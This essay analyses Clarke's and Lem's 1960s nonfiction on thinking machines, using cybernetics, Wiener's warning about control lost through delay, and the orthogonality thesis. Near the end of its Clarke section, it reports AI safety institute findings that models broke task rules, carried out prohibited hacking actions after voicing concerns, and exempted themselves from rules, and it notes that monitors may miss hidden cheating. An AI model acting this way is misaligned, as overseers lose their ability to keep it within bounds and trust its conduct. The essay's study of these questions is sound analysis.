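# Stanisław Lem's and Arthur C. Clarke's nonfiction on machine intelligence

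## Clarke, Lem and the cybernetics they read

The science fiction writers Arthur C. Clarke (1917–2008), an Englishman, and Stanisław Lem (1921–2006), a Pole, both published nonfiction books in the early 1960s that discuss thinking machines at length. Clarke's *Profiles of the Future* (1962) surveys what technology might and might not achieve. The fourth chapter of Lem's *Summa Technologiae* (1964) is on what he called intellectronics (spelled "intelectronics" in the English translation), the technology of machines that do intellectual work. Both books draw on cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines, organisms and societies, which the American mathematician Norbert Wiener founded in the 1940s.

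It is unclear whether such books are technical arguments by novelists or fiction without characters. When Lem's book came out, the philosopher Leszek Kołakowski complained that Lem had fused solid information with fantastic ideas so completely that nobody could tell them apart. His review, from November 1964, is quoted by the Polish scholar Paweł Majewski in *Between an Animal and a Machine* (2018). Lem's own account of his method does little to separate them, because it groups guesses with deductions. He proposes to treat whatever "can be guessed and deduced from the premises known to us today".

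### The authors and their books

Clarke's training and early jobs were in physics, radio and writing rather than computing. He served in the Royal Air Force from 1941 to 1946 as a radar specialist, taught at a radio school, and spent most of those years on ground-controlled approach, a system in which an operator follows an incoming aircraft on radar and radios corrections to the pilot. In October 1945 the magazine *Wireless World* published his famous proposal for communications satellites in geostationary orbit. A satellite about 36,000 kilometres above the equator orbits in the time the Earth takes to rotate once, so it stays above one spot and can relay signals. The height follows from Newtonian mechanics, so any reader could check it, and engineers had such satellites working within twenty years. After the war Clarke took a first-class degree in mathematics and physics at King's College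 London, worked as assistant editor of *Physics Abstracts*, and wrote popular books on space flight.

Lem studied medicine because the Soviet authorities who took over Lwów in 1939 barred him from the Polytechnic for his "bourgeois" origin. He completed the course in Kraków after the war but skipped the final examinations to avoid a career as an army doctor. A job as a research assistant mattered more for his later nonfiction than his medical training did. Mieczysław Choynowski, who ran a seminar on science for assistants at the Jagiellonian University, wrote to institutions in the United States and Canada asking for books for Polish scholars. Lem reviewed scientific publications for the seminar's journal and taught himself English from the new arrivals. He never built machines himself, but he read the primary texts of cybernetics. According to Majewski, he worked through Wiener's *Cybernetics*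 with a dictionary in his hand.

In Poland, official philosophy condemned cybernetics as "a reactionary pseudoscience" until 1956, and participants in an editorial meeting accused one of Lem's novels for teenagers of smuggling it in under the invented name "mechaneuristics". Lem's first book on the subject, *Dialogues*, came out in 1957, soon after the ban was lifted. It consists of eight conversations between the naive Hylas and the sage Philonous, two characters borrowed from the philosopher George Berkeley. They discuss whether an atom-by-atom copy of a person would be that person, how an embryo becomes more ordered when disorder increases according to physics, whether a network of any material could be conscious, and whether an engineer could transfer a brain into an artificial one.

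According to Majewski, the two speakers mostly show that their attempts to define consciousness fail. Lem came to think the book put too much faith in cybernetics. He also thought he had written it too early, since reviewers understood little of it. He added two annexes to the second edition of 1972, the first of which reassessed cybernetics after sixteen years. No English translation appeared until 2021. The publisher's notice for it, Penguin Australia's *Dialogues* (2021), quotes Lem's later description of his mood when writing the book as "almost limitless cognitive optimism".

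*Profiles of the Future* began as essays that Clarke wrote for magazines, several of them for *Playboy*, between 1959 and 1961. He revised the book in 1973, the early 1980s and 1999. He added his best-known sentence, that any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic, in the 1973 revision.

The *Summa* has a more complicated publication history. Its Kraków publisher issued it twice in 1964, and Lem altered the text for the editions of 1967 and 1974. He also dropped a ninth chapter, on art and technology, which Kołakowski had attacked. English readers had only fragments until 2013, when the University of Minnesota Press published Joanna Zylinska's complete translation. *Forgotten Masterwork*, a notice on Lem's official site, Lem.pl, dates the translation to almost fifty years after the original. Zylinska worked from the 1974 text, so an English quotation attributed to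 Lem in 1964 may therefore include changes he made up to ten years later. If a claim about his foresight depends on a difference of a few years, it can be verified only against the first Polish edition.

### Feedback, the homeostat and requisite variety

Feedback is the return of a system's output to its input. Negative feedback counteracts a change, as when a thermostat measures the temperature and turns the heating down because the room is too warm. Positive feedback amplifies a change, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the sound grows to a howl. Clarke's wartime radar procedure used negative feedback with people in the loop, since the aircraft's error on the screen determined the next correction.

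A loop can fail through delay alone. Suppose a room is 8 degrees too warm and a controller removes, at each step, exactly the error it reads. If the reading is current, the error drops from 8 to 0 and stays there. Now let the controller act on the reading from one step earlier, so that

$$e_{t+1} = e_t - e_{t-1},$$

where $e_t$ is the error at step $t$ and the controller has no reading to act on at the first step. The error then runs 8, 8, 0, −8, −8, 0, 8 and so on without end. The controller is no weaker than before, yet it now keeps up the very swings it should remove.

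Lem had based a critique of the planned economy on this effect in the seventh of his *Dialogues*. As Majewski summarises the argument, a central planner replaces short links between supply and demand with a chain of offices. Decisions move up the chain until the centre has more information than it can handle, corrections arrive late, and the economy oscillates.

A homeostat is a system that keeps its essential variables within limits despite disturbances. The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built a device of that name in 1948, and Majewski calls it the first practical success of cybernetics. It had four units, each with a magnetic needle whose position affected the other three. The electrical connections stayed the same while the needles were near the centre. When a needle went out of bounds, a stepping switch changed that unit's connections to an arbitrary new setting, and kept changing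 them until the needles settled. The four switches had 25 positions each, giving 390,625 combinations, and Ashby had not specified which were stable. If an experimenter reversed a connection, the device went through settings again until it reached a stable one.

Lem applies the idea of homeostasis broadly. He treats skeletons, fangs and the regulation of body temperature as its products, and technology as the same tendency continued by artificial means. In his opening chapter he even describes the Cold War as a system of mostly positive feedback that swings between crisis and détente.

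Ashby also found a limit that binds every regulator, the part of a system (or a machine attached to it) that does the work of keeping it within bounds. His law of requisite variety, from *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), concerns "variety" in the plain sense of the number of different possibilities:

$$V_O \ge \frac{V_D}{V_R}$$

Here $V_D$ is the number of different disturbances, $V_R$ the number of different responses the regulator can make, and $V_O$ the number of different outcomes that remain possible. The law assumes that, under any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Each outcome can then arise from at most one disturbance per response, or $V_R$ disturbances in all. The outcomes together can therefore arise from at most $V_O \times V_R$ disturbances, so $V_D$ can be no larger than $V_O \times V_R$.

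A dial with six positions, numbered 0 to 5 in a ring, illustrates the law. A disturbance sets the dial to any of the six, and the regulator may then turn it forward by 0, 1 or 2 places. With three possible responses, the regulator can reduce the six positions to no fewer than 6 ÷ 3 = 2 outcomes. It can achieve this by turning the dial to 2 from positions 0, 1 and 2, and to 5 from positions 3, 4 and 5. To bring the dial to the same position every time, it would need six responses. Anyone who proposes a machine to govern something as varied as a society has to explain where the machine's variety of responses will come from.

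### The black box and the machine that learns

Neither the law nor the homeostat requires anybody to know what a regulator is made of. Cyberneticists took from electrical engineers the idea of the black box, a device whose users know only its inputs and outputs. Lem writes that people once completely understood their tools, such as a hammer or a bow. In an industrial society no single person understands every device, but each device is understood by somebody, so society as a whole understands them all. He adds that cybernetics could end even this collective understanding by producing regulators whose workings nobody knows, and that nobody would mind as long as the right outputs followed the inputs. The example Lem develops furthest is Ashby's intelligence amplifier, a machine to multiply a person's power to solve problems.

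Lem's evidence that such systems can exist is the human body, which its owner runs without knowing how. The body shows that an opaque system can work, but not that an engineer can produce one to order, and Lem himself says evolution needed more than two billion years. He also doesn't address here how hard such a system is to test. A box with only 20 on-off inputs has 1,048,576 possible settings, so a user who has tried a thousand of them knows what the box does in those cases and is trusting it in the rest.

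By the time both men were writing, one kind of machine, the perceptron, could form its own rule from examples. The American psychologist Frank Rosenblatt described it in 1958. In its simplest form, it multiplies each input $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$, adds up the results, and outputs "yes" if the sum exceeds a threshold $\theta$ and "no" otherwise. A trainer shows it examples, and its weights change only when its output is wrong. The weights of the active inputs go up after a wrong "no" and down after a wrong "yes". If some set of weights sorts all the examples correctly, this procedure finds one in a finite number of corrections.

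Often no such set exists. A simple perceptron cannot learn to answer "yes" only when exactly one of two inputs is on. Each weight would have to exceed $\theta$ while their sum did not, and $\theta$ could not be negative, because the answer must be "no" when both inputs are off. These conditions contradict one another. Machines with more layers of units do not have this limit, though in 1960 nobody had a good general method of training them.

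To decide whether a learning machine had begun to think, the English mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950 to treat it as a black box and judge only its performance. In his imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which, while the man tries to mislead. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often. He expected that in about fifty years machines would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes of questions. Critics objected at once that a machine might produce all the right words and feel nothing. The game cannot settle this objection because it tests only the machine's outputs.

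### Wiener's warning of 1960

While Clarke was still working on his essays, Wiener (1960), the founder of cybernetics, published *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* in *Science*, about what learning machines might do to the people who used them. He disputed the comforting assumption that nothing comes out of a machine except what people have put in, so that they can always step in and change its course. His counterexample was an IBM checkers program. A simple game-playing machine scores each possible move by a weighted sum of factors such as pieces gained and mobility, then plays the highest-scoring move. The learning version also stopped from time to time to review past games and work out which weights would have gone best with winning. After 10 to 20 hours, it could beat the person who had programmed it, though it was still clumsy in the endgame because it used one strategy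 throughout.

Wiener's warning applies even to machines no cleverer than people, because a machine may simply be faster, and people may then understand what it has done only long after it has finished. Human control, he argued, is itself a feedback process. Like the late thermostat, it can fail through delay. The power to switch a machine off is of little use to someone who does not know in time that it needs switching off, just as a patient with sound muscles cannot stand up if he has no sense of where his limbs are.

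Wiener's examples also show that a machine can be given the wrong purpose. If the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output, Wiener writes, he may go bankrupt with a huge stock of unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Six months is enough time to act, but the owner's target leaves out sales and he gets no report from the warehouse. In a graver example, a machine for nuclear war would have to learn from war games because nobody can train it on real wars. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points in a way that destroys the country. Speed makes such mistakes harder to catch, but a slow machine could make them too. Wiener addresses both problems when he concludes that people who cannot interfere once a machine has started had better be sure that its purpose is "the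 purpose which we really desire".

### Three tests for a technical argument

Call a piece of reasoning technical if it goes from stated premises through a stated mechanism to a conclusion that could be shown wrong. This gives three questions to put to any passage of Clarke or Lem:

- Are the premises stated, and does the author say where they come from?
- Is there a mechanism that leads from the premises to the conclusion?
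- Could the conclusion fail?

Wiener's article does fairly well. Its main premise rests on a machine that existed, though he cites no publication about it. The mechanism it describes is delay in a feedback loop. Its conclusion would fail if people who ran fast learning machines always caught errors in time. Wiener also reports his friends' forecast that a machine would play master chess within 10 to 25 years, or between 1970 and 1985. The chess machine Belle earned a master's rating in the United States in 1983. If no machine had done so by 1985, the forecast would have been clearly wrong.

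Cybernetic vocabulary alone meets none of these requirements. In 1974 the Polish writer Józef Kossecki partly attributed the eighteenth-century partitions of Poland to the decline of the nobility, which he said had served as the nation's "homeostat". Majewski cites this as an example of precise terminology turning into loose metaphor. Ashby's homeostat had needles with marked limits and switches that moved when a needle crossed them. Kossecki names no quantity that the nobility kept within bounds and no way to tell whether it was doing so. Wiener had warned early on against such hopes for applying cybernetics to the social sciences, where the observer disturbs what he observes. Lem applies the same words to economies and moral codes, so each use needs to be checked for a mechanism.

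Lem says near the start of the *Summa* that the mechanism of individual technologies "does not interest me much", but an argument can still explain how something works without specifying how it is built. For example, the law of requisite variety rules out some regulators, and it holds whether a regulator is made of valves, clerks or nerve cells.

The tests do not include whether a forecast came true, because a lucky guess can come true and a careful argument can rest on a premise that later proves false. A forecast that something will happen "one day" can never be refuted, and books about the future are full of such forecasts. A flat denial is easier to refute. Lem writes that there will be no artificial people, because nobody needs them. A single artificial person would refute him, provided he had first said what would count as one.

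## Clarke's 1962 case that machines will succeed humans

The first two chapters of Clarke's *Profiles of the Future*, both titled "Hazards of Prophecy", describe experts who wrongly declared something impossible, sometimes shortly before somebody did it. Clarke sorts their mistakes into two classes and relies on this distinction near the end of the book, when he discusses machines that think. Arsov (2025), in *Quotes*, prints long extracts from the 1999 edition and notes many of the places where Clarke had changed the 1962 text.

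### Failures of nerve and of imagination

Clarke calls it a failure of nerve when a forecaster has all the relevant facts but refuses to accept the conclusion they lead to. One of his examples is Professor A. W. Bickerton, who in 1926 called a rocket to the Moon basically impossible. A projectile must travel at 7 miles (about 11.2 kilometres) a second to leave the Earth, and at that speed each gram of it carries 15,180 calories of energy. Nitroglycerine holds less than 1,500 calories a gram, so Bickerton concluded that it could not lift even itself away from the Earth.

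His sums were right, but he had assumed that the fuel must escape along with the payload. A rocket burns most of its fuel close to the Earth, and only the payload has to reach full speed. Clarke answers that ten pounds of nitroglycerine for each pound of payload would supply the energy. Even this is a minimum, because a rocket also spends energy on accelerating fuel that it has not yet burned. If all the energy went into the exhaust, the gases would leave at about 3.5 kilometres a second, and the standard rocket equation gives the ratio of the starting mass to the final mass:

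$$\frac{m_0}{m_1} = e^{v/v_e} = e^{11.2/3.5} \approx 24$$

So the rocket would need about 23 pounds of fuel for each pound of everything else, which is heavy but not impossible. The rocket pioneers Tsiolkovsky and Goddard had also pointed out years earlier that kerosene and liquid oxygen hold much more energy than nitroglycerine. The Soviet probe Lunik II reached the Moon in 1959.

Clarke finds a failure of imagination more forgivable. The forecaster reasons correctly from the available facts but makes no allowance for an important fact that is still undiscovered. In 1835 the French philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that astronomers could learn the distances and motions of the heavenly bodies but never their chemical composition. Nobody could fetch a sample from a star, and no instrument of the time could analyse one from a distance. Physicists later developed the spectroscope, which splits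 light into its colours. Each element emits and absorbs particular colours, so astronomers can identify the elements in a star from its light.

The physicist Ernest Rutherford made a similar mistake when he mocked the idea of harnessing the energy of the atom. He had not allowed for a reaction that releases more energy than it takes to start, and the fission of uranium turned out to be one. Clarke concludes that the master of a field is often a poor guide to its future. His first law is that a distinguished but elderly scientist is almost certainly right to call something possible, and "very probably wrong" to call it impossible. ("Elderly", he adds, means over thirty in physics.)

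Clarke supports the law with examples of experts who wrongly ruled something out. He doesn't list the cases in which experts were right, so readers can't work out how often they are wrong when they call something impossible. Experts have correctly ruled out perpetual motion for centuries, for example, and Clarke himself dismisses it as a wild dream. If experts had called a hundred things impossible and been right about ninety, the other ten could still fill two chapters.

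Clarke's cases support the more modest conclusion that a proof of impossibility fails if one of its assumptions is false, as Bickerton's was about the fuel. Finding such an error means that the thing may be possible, but leaves open whether and when anybody will build it. Clarke mostly accepts this. He writes in his introduction that he wants to mark the boundaries of possible futures, that he follows each possibility as if its rivals did not exist, and that his only concern is "with what, not with when". His table of long-expected inventions includes telephones and spaceships alongside levitation and telepathy, and he doesn't say which of the unachieved ones are impossible.

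Clarke's own account of the English mathematician Charles Babbage shows that someone can know a machine is possible without knowing whether it is ten years away or a hundred and twenty. According to the version of the chapter that Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke* reprints, Babbage had worked out the principles of automatic computing by 1819. But nobody could yet cut gears precisely enough for his machine, and really fast computers had to wait for the electronics of the 1940s.

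Clarke moves from what is possible to what will happen by adding the principle that people will achieve anything theoretically possible "if it is desired greatly enough". The principle cannot be proved wrong, because he offers no measure of desire apart from the result. If nobody builds something, he can always reply that nobody wanted it enough. His argument in the chapter on machines still depends on this principle, because he writes there that "the machine is going to take over", not just that machines might replace people.

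### The seven steps of "The Obsolescence of Man"

A Japanese reader's notes on *Profiles Of The Future* trace this chapter to *Playboy* for July 1961, where it had the title "Machina ex Deux". Clarke wrote it as a magazine essay, full of jokes and digressions, and numbered nothing. In order, the argument goes like this:

1. Tools shaped human evolution. An ape-man who used sharp stones no longer needed large canine teeth, and did better with an upright posture and nimble hands. Clarke quotes the anthropologist Sherwood Washburn in support. This is evidence about the past. When Clarke goes on to say that people will now give way to their own tool, as the ape-men did, he argues by analogy.
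2. The brain is a physical system, which Clarke describes as ten billion switches wired together. The anatomy is evidence, although later counts put the number of neurons at about 86 billion. That thinking consists of nothing more than this switching is an assertion.
3. Machines can learn, and so can go beyond what their designers put into them. Clarke relies here on Wiener, who had a learning checkers program to point to. This is evidence at second hand.
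4. Electronic parts are about a million times faster than neurons, and engineers can make them very small. This is evidence.
5. Machines will therefore become much more intelligent than people. Clarke sees "every reason to suppose" so, but steps 2 to 4 do not yield this conclusion on their own, so it is an assertion.
6. People may merge with machines for a time, as cyborgs, until the living part becomes a hindrance. Artificial organs are evidence that people can merge with machines. That the partnership must end is an assertion.
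7. It is no tragedy to be succeeded. Individuals die, so a species should not expect to live for ever. This is an analogy in support of a value judgement.

The most careful work is in step 4. Clarke writes that engineers of the 1950s could pack up to 100,000 components into a cubic foot. At that density, ten billion components take up

$$\frac{10^{10}}{10^{5}} = 100{,}000 \text{ cubic feet},$$

or a room 100 feet square with a ten-foot ceiling. This fits the edition of 1962, in which, as Arsov notes, Clarke put a computer as complex as the brain on a single floor of the Empire State Building. A neurophysiologist of the 1950s had claimed that an electronic brain would need the whole building, with Niagara Falls to cool it. That estimate assumed vacuum tubes, and Clarke classes it with the old denials of flight because the transistor had already overtaken it. The mathematician John von Neumann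 had calculated that electronic cells could be ten billion times more efficient than living ones, and Clarke concludes that a matchbox might eventually be enough.

Clarke adds that engineers can often make a machine smaller by using faster parts, since one fast part can do the work of many slow ones in turn. This saves switches but not memory, because the machine must still store the state and connections of every neuron it imitates.

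A matchbox full of fast switches will not think until somebody works out how to connect them. *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, a forecast from the 1990s, is as confident as Clarke about hardware and predicts that a personal computer will match the brain in less than fifty years, but it leaves open where the software would come from. An essay in MIT Technology Review makes the same objection more rudely: "If you move your arms faster you won't get brighter."

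That is a fair reply to anyone who argues from speed alone. The essay's own forecast now looks wrong, though, because its author saw no technology in prospect that would lead to intelligent machines. Machines have since taken over a good deal of work that people then thought required intelligence, and they learned to do most of it from examples, on very fast hardware. Step 3 therefore matters more than the rest of Clarke's case suggests, and speed matters largely because it makes learning practical.

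Clarke also argues that living tissue is a poor material to build with. He asks the reader to close one eye and stare at the middle letter of the word PHOTOGRAPHY, which makes the ends of the word blur. He says no camera ever made performs so badly. The demonstration shows that evolution can produce an organ with obvious defects, although people can still read the whole word by moving their eyes. But it gives no reason to believe that brains are similarly bad at thinking.

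Clarke's argument from space is better. Machines can survive cold, vacuum and journeys of centuries that people cannot, so they will probably do most exploration, but this does not show that they will replace people on Earth.

Clarke wrongly reports in this chapter that Turing shot himself a few years after showing how to build thinking machines, and he hints that there is a moral in it. Robinson (1999) explains in *Space-age Odysseus* that Turing took cyanide after the authorities had prosecuted him as a homosexual and forced him to undergo hormone treatment. None of the seven steps in Clarke's argument depends on this story.

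Step 6 has an odd connection with Ashby's homeostat through the word "cyborg". Manfred Clynes and Nathan Kline, the two Americans who coined it, defined a cyborg as an extended system "functioning as a homeostatic system", meaning that the attached machines help keep the body within its limits. Clarke takes the idea much further, imagining people who temporarily become a spaceship or a television network. He then asks how long such a partnership could last. He thinks the living part must eventually go because it is slow and fragile.

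A small calculation shows what slowness would cost. Suppose a machine does 99 percent of a task a million times faster than a person could, and a person does the other 1 percent at normal speed. Compared with a person working alone, the pair is faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{0.01 + 0.99/10^{6}} \approx 100.$$

Without the person, the factor would be a million. An owner who cares only about speed would therefore remove the person, but one who wants human judgement in the result would accept the delay. Clarke's "must" holds only if competition drives out the owners who accept the delay. That is an economic forecast, and Clarke writes in his own introduction that economics has no general laws that make prediction possible.

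Step 7 is a value judgement, and the comparison with individual death gives it little support. Everybody dies, but people still care a great deal about how and when they die and what they leave behind. Clarke borrows Nietzsche's image of man as a rope stretched between the animal and the superhuman, and calls that a noble purpose to have served. The purpose would be noble only if something at the far end were worth reaching. A reader could accept the first six steps and take them as a reason to stop building such machines.

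### Losing control to speed alone

Clarke also writes in the chapter that even machines less intelligent than us might escape from our control "by sheer speed of ...", a claim that does not depend on step 5. He draws it from Wiener's warning, which he quotes, that human correction may arrive too late.

If a machine takes $r$ actions a second, and its operator needs $d$ seconds to notice a fault and stop it, the machine completes $r \times d$ actions first. For example, a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second to a stock exchange will send 20,000 if its operator needs 20 seconds. The formula is the same however intelligent the machine is. At Clarke's ratio of a million to one, a machine performs as many operations during one second of human hesitation as a person would in eleven and a half days.

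"Escape from control" could mean that the operator stops the machine too late or can never stop it. Speed alone causes only the first. To keep running against its operator's will, a machine would need a way to prevent or survive being switched off, and finding one takes something closer to intelligence. The exception is a machine that people depend on so heavily that they dare not switch it off. A fast machine would also still have to wait for many slow processes, such as concrete setting.

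Engineers can fit a brake that is as fast as the machine. Stock exchanges, for example, use automatic rules that halt trading when prices fall too far. But such a brake can often only stop everything, which doesn't help with an aircraft in flight or a hospital ventilator. According to Ashby's law, a system that has to keep running needs a controller with more responses than that, and a human supervisor has many but may be too slow to use them.

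Even people who doubt the rest of Clarke's case can accept this part. Scaruffi (2018), in *Intelligence is not Artificial*, sees no danger of superhuman intelligence in the immediate future, but does expect machines so fast that controlling them becomes "a major project in itself". Clarke's argument here is the best technical reasoning in the chapter, because its premises are quantities that an engineer can measure and its mechanism is ordinary delay. Its main weakness is that Clarke says only what "might" happen, which makes the argument hard to refute.

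### Whether intelligence brings cooperation

Clarke is sure that a machine that surpassed people would not harm them. "The higher the intelligence, the greater the degree of cooperativeness," he writes. He thinks people who imagine hostile machines are projecting their own aggressive instincts, "inherited from the jungle". He implies that if men and machines ever go to war, men will start it. Arsov marks no difference between the editions in this passage.

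Clarke has a point that people project their own aggression onto machines. Animals evolved aggression because they competed for food, mates and territory, and a machine without that history need not be aggressive. But people owe their cooperativeness to the same history, so the machine would not inherit kindness either. Clarke's argument is therefore a reason to expect indifference, and an indifferent machine can still do harm, like the one in Wiener's bottle factory.

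Other parts of the chapter also weaken his argument. He says that the use of tools led to the extinction of the ape-men who first picked them up, so their more intelligent successors did not keep them alive. He also writes that intelligence is "developed by struggle and conflict" and expects it to develop fully in the harsh conditions of space. He may mean struggle with the environment rather than with rivals, but a machine that needed scarce fuel might do better by taking it from others.

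Fifty years later, in *The Superintelligent Will*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) defended a thesis that contradicts Clarke's confidence. The orthogonality thesis, named after the mathematical word for "at right angles", holds that an artificial mind could combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any final goal. *Arguing orthogonality published form*, a later defence of the thesis, compares it with David Hume's view that reason and morality are independent. It also suggests "efficiency" as a better word than "intelligence", since the thesis concerns the ability to solve problems with limited resources.

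A simple planning machine shows why the two might come apart. For each action $a$ open to it, the machine estimates how good the results will be according to some measure $U$, and then takes the action with the highest estimate:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \; \mathbb{E}[U \mid a]$$

The machine's skill is its ability to predict the consequences of each action, while $U$ defines its goal. If a programmer reverses the sign of $U$ in a strong chess program, the program uses the same knowledge of chess to search for the moves that are worst for its own side.

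Abilities and aims are harder to separate in machines that learn, because training shapes both together, and an engineer may find no separate part that holds the goal. The orthogonality thesis is also only about what is possible, while Clarke's sentence describes a tendency. Nearly every intelligent machine ever built could turn out cooperative without contradicting Bostrom. But Clarke goes further than a tendency when he calls the idea that intelligent machines must be hostile so absurd that it is hardly worth refuting, and he offers only the link between intelligence and cooperation against it. If the orthogonality thesis is right, a hostile machine is possible, and Clarke had spent two chapters warning against people who dismiss possibilities.

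Clarke could try to defend his claim by defining "intelligence" to include good will. The claim would then be true by definition, but useless for judging a machine that is only very good at solving problems.

He has a better reply: cooperation benefits those who cooperate, and intelligent agents recognize this. VoxEU's *Why societies cooperate* describes how Proto and colleagues tested this on people. Pairs of players repeated the same game, so each could respond to the other's earlier moves. Each series ended at random, with a probability the experimenters controlled. They found that intelligence was the main condition for cooperation, while warm feelings and good norms had only a small, temporary effect.

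Game theory supplies the mechanism. Suppose that in each round two players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both cheat, while a player who cheats a cooperating partner gets 5. After any cheating, the partner cheats for ever. If the game continues after each round with probability $\delta$, steady cooperation is at least as good as cheating when

$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; 5 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}, \quad \text{that is, when } \delta \ge \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

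Unlike a short-sighted player, who sees only the 5 points, a more intelligent player also sees the long run of single points that follows, and so cooperates even without kindness.

The reasoning depends on the partner's power to retaliate. Suppose human retaliation did not reduce a machine's score, so that it still got 3 points a round after cheating. The condition would become $\delta \ge 1$, which no game that might end can meet. Clarke's reply therefore works best while people and machines need one another, and it weakens if machines far surpass people, as his chapter predicts. The people in the experiments had roughly equal power.

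Testers can now measure something close to cooperativeness in machines by counting how often an AI model breaks the rules of its task. They can then check whether more capable models break the rules less often.

Even if the strongest models cheated least, that would not settle the matter in Clarke's favour, because models from different companies differ in training as well as ability. A company that builds strong models may also train them hard against cheating, and that training could explain the low rate. To separate the effects of training and ability, a laboratory would have to train models of several sizes on the same data with the same rewards, and see whether cheating falls as ability rises. It could also take a single model and change only the rewards.

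Cheating is also hard to count. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) analyzed unprompted cheating by models, which it defined as going outside a task's permitted scope or doing something the rules prohibited. An automated monitor read each model's reasoning and actions, and AISI treats the results as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases. The American standards agency NIST likewise warns that its own cheating figures are detections by one tool, not absolute claims about any model. If more capable models hide their cheating better, a falling rate could partly reflect the monitor missing more cases.

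AISI's individual cases count against Clarke. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions in hacking exercises and then carried them out. Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules and made exceptions for itself. Neither model broke the rules because it misunderstood them. AISI also warns that cheating may do more damage as models improve, even if the rate stays the same. A model that cheats in 5 percent of runs would cause more harm overall than a weaker one that cheats in 40 percent if each instance did ten times the damage.

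## Lem's 1964 forecast that science will run out of scientists

Clarke thought people would achieve anything possible if they wanted it badly enough. Lem agreed that people can reach almost any goal, but he expected them to lose interest in many goals on the way. His example in *Summa Technologiae* is the alchemists' gold. A nineteenth-century scientist would have said that turning mercury into gold was impossible. Physicists now know how to do it but don't bother, because the same physics gave them nuclear energy, which is worth far more and which no alchemist had imagined.

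Lem treats the artificial human being in the same way. He writes that engineers will certainly be able to build an electronic copy of a living brain one day, but that no one will do it. He also thinks that people choose only the goal, while nature determines how they can reach it and what they must give up. People can fly, for example, but not by flapping their arms. They may one day live almost for ever, but only by giving up their present bodies, and that sacrifice may make the goal absurd.

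It is harder to predict what people will want than what physics allows. Nobody makes gold in a reactor because mining it costs much less. Lem has no such cost comparison for a copied brain and simply asserts that artificial people are unnecessary. He argues that a civilisation will want some other kind of thinking machine because he expects science to run out of scientists, leaving work that people can't do by themselves.

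### The growth figures

Lem measures the speed of science by the number of specialist journals, which he says has doubled every fifteen years since the seventeenth century. His endnote names *Science Since Babylon* (1961) by Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science at Yale. Infostory's *The Birth and Growth of Scientific Journals* (2013) quotes Price's explanation that each advance produces new ones at a steady birth rate, so the number of births is proportional to the existing "population of discoveries". Lem repeats this almost word for word. If $N$ is the number of discoveries and $k$ the birth rate, then

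$$\frac{dN}{dt} = kN, \qquad N(t) = N_0\,e^{kt},$$

and a doubling time of fifteen years means that $k$ is about 4.6 percent a year.

Lem then says that the world has about 100,000 scientific journals and will have a million in 2000. From 1964, his own rule gives only about half as many:

$$100{,}000 \times 2^{36/15} \approx 528{,}000$$

At this rate, a tenfold increase takes fifty years, as Price points out in a passage that The Portal Wiki's *Science Since Babylon* reproduces. So 100,000 journals in 1950 would become a million in 2000. Hothmer, in a later paper on scientific periodicals, read the same million off a version of Price's graph. Starting from 1974, the date of the translated edition, 100,000 journals would have grown to only about 330,000 by 2000. Lem probably took both numbers from Price and described the earlier one as current, though this is a guess that fits the figures.

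The starting figure is also too high. Garfield's *In Truth, The 'Flood' Of Scientific Literature Is Only A Myth* quotes Price's 1963 count of 50,000 scientific periodicals founded, of which 30,000 were still appearing. In *The Chicago lectures*, Price put the number still appearing at about 35,000 and said that two out of every three journals stop publishing. That would mean about 105,000 had been founded, so Lem may have counted defunct journals too. Using a stricter definition, Mabe (2003), in *The growth and number of journals*, found 14,694 active refereed journals in 2001. By Mabe's count, the number doubled about every twenty years over most of three centuries, but every sixteen during the boom of 1945 to 1976, when Lem was writing.

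Lem also says that the pace of science had not changed in three hundred years. But *Growth rates of modern science* counts cited works and finds that their number grew by less than 1 percent a year until the middle of the eighteenth century, and that the growth rate then tripled from one phase to the next.

These errors affect the date when exponential growth must end, but not the claim that it must. Lem expects the curve to start flattening thirty to seventy years after he writes, or between 1994 and 2034. At his doubling time, overestimating the present size of science by a factor of ten would put the ceiling fifty years too early.

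Lem makes a worse error about the number of scientists. He writes that every inhabitant of the Earth would be a scientist in about fifty years. If scientists double every ten years, their number grows 32-fold in fifty. The world had about 3.3 billion people in 1964, so for Lem to be right, about 100 million of them would already have had to be scientists. Mabe cites UNESCO surveys that found only five to six million researchers several decades later. Starting from one million scientists in 1964, and with a constant population, it would take about 117 years for everyone to be a scientist. Price allowed "another couple of centuries" before there would be dozens of scientists for every man, woman, child and dog.

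### Output per scientist

Lem's most interesting figures concern what scientists produce. He writes that the number of scientists doubles every ten years, but the number of discoveries only every thirty. With both set to 1 at the start, his figures give:

| Years passed | Scientists | Discoveries | Discoveries per scientist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 1.26 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 4 | 1.59 | 0.40 |
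| 30 | 8 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 60 | 64 | 4 | 0.06 |

In thirty years, output per scientist falls to a quarter. In general it halves every fifteen years, because

$$\frac{2^{t/30}}{2^{t/10}} = 2^{-t/15}.$$

Lem doesn't say where the thirty years come from. A review of Price's work in The New York Review of Books gives a doubling time of ten to fifteen years for science as a whole and twenty years for "really very good" work. The twenty-year figure is consistent with a rule for authors and journals that Price (1965) set out in *Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science*. About half of all papers come from a core the size of the square root of the total, such as 1,000 people out of a million. If the total doubles every ten years, its square root doubles every twenty.

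With twenty years in place of thirty, output per scientist would still fall, but more slowly, to about 35 percent of its initial level after thirty years. But the result depends heavily on what counts as a discovery, which Lem never defines.

### The information barrier

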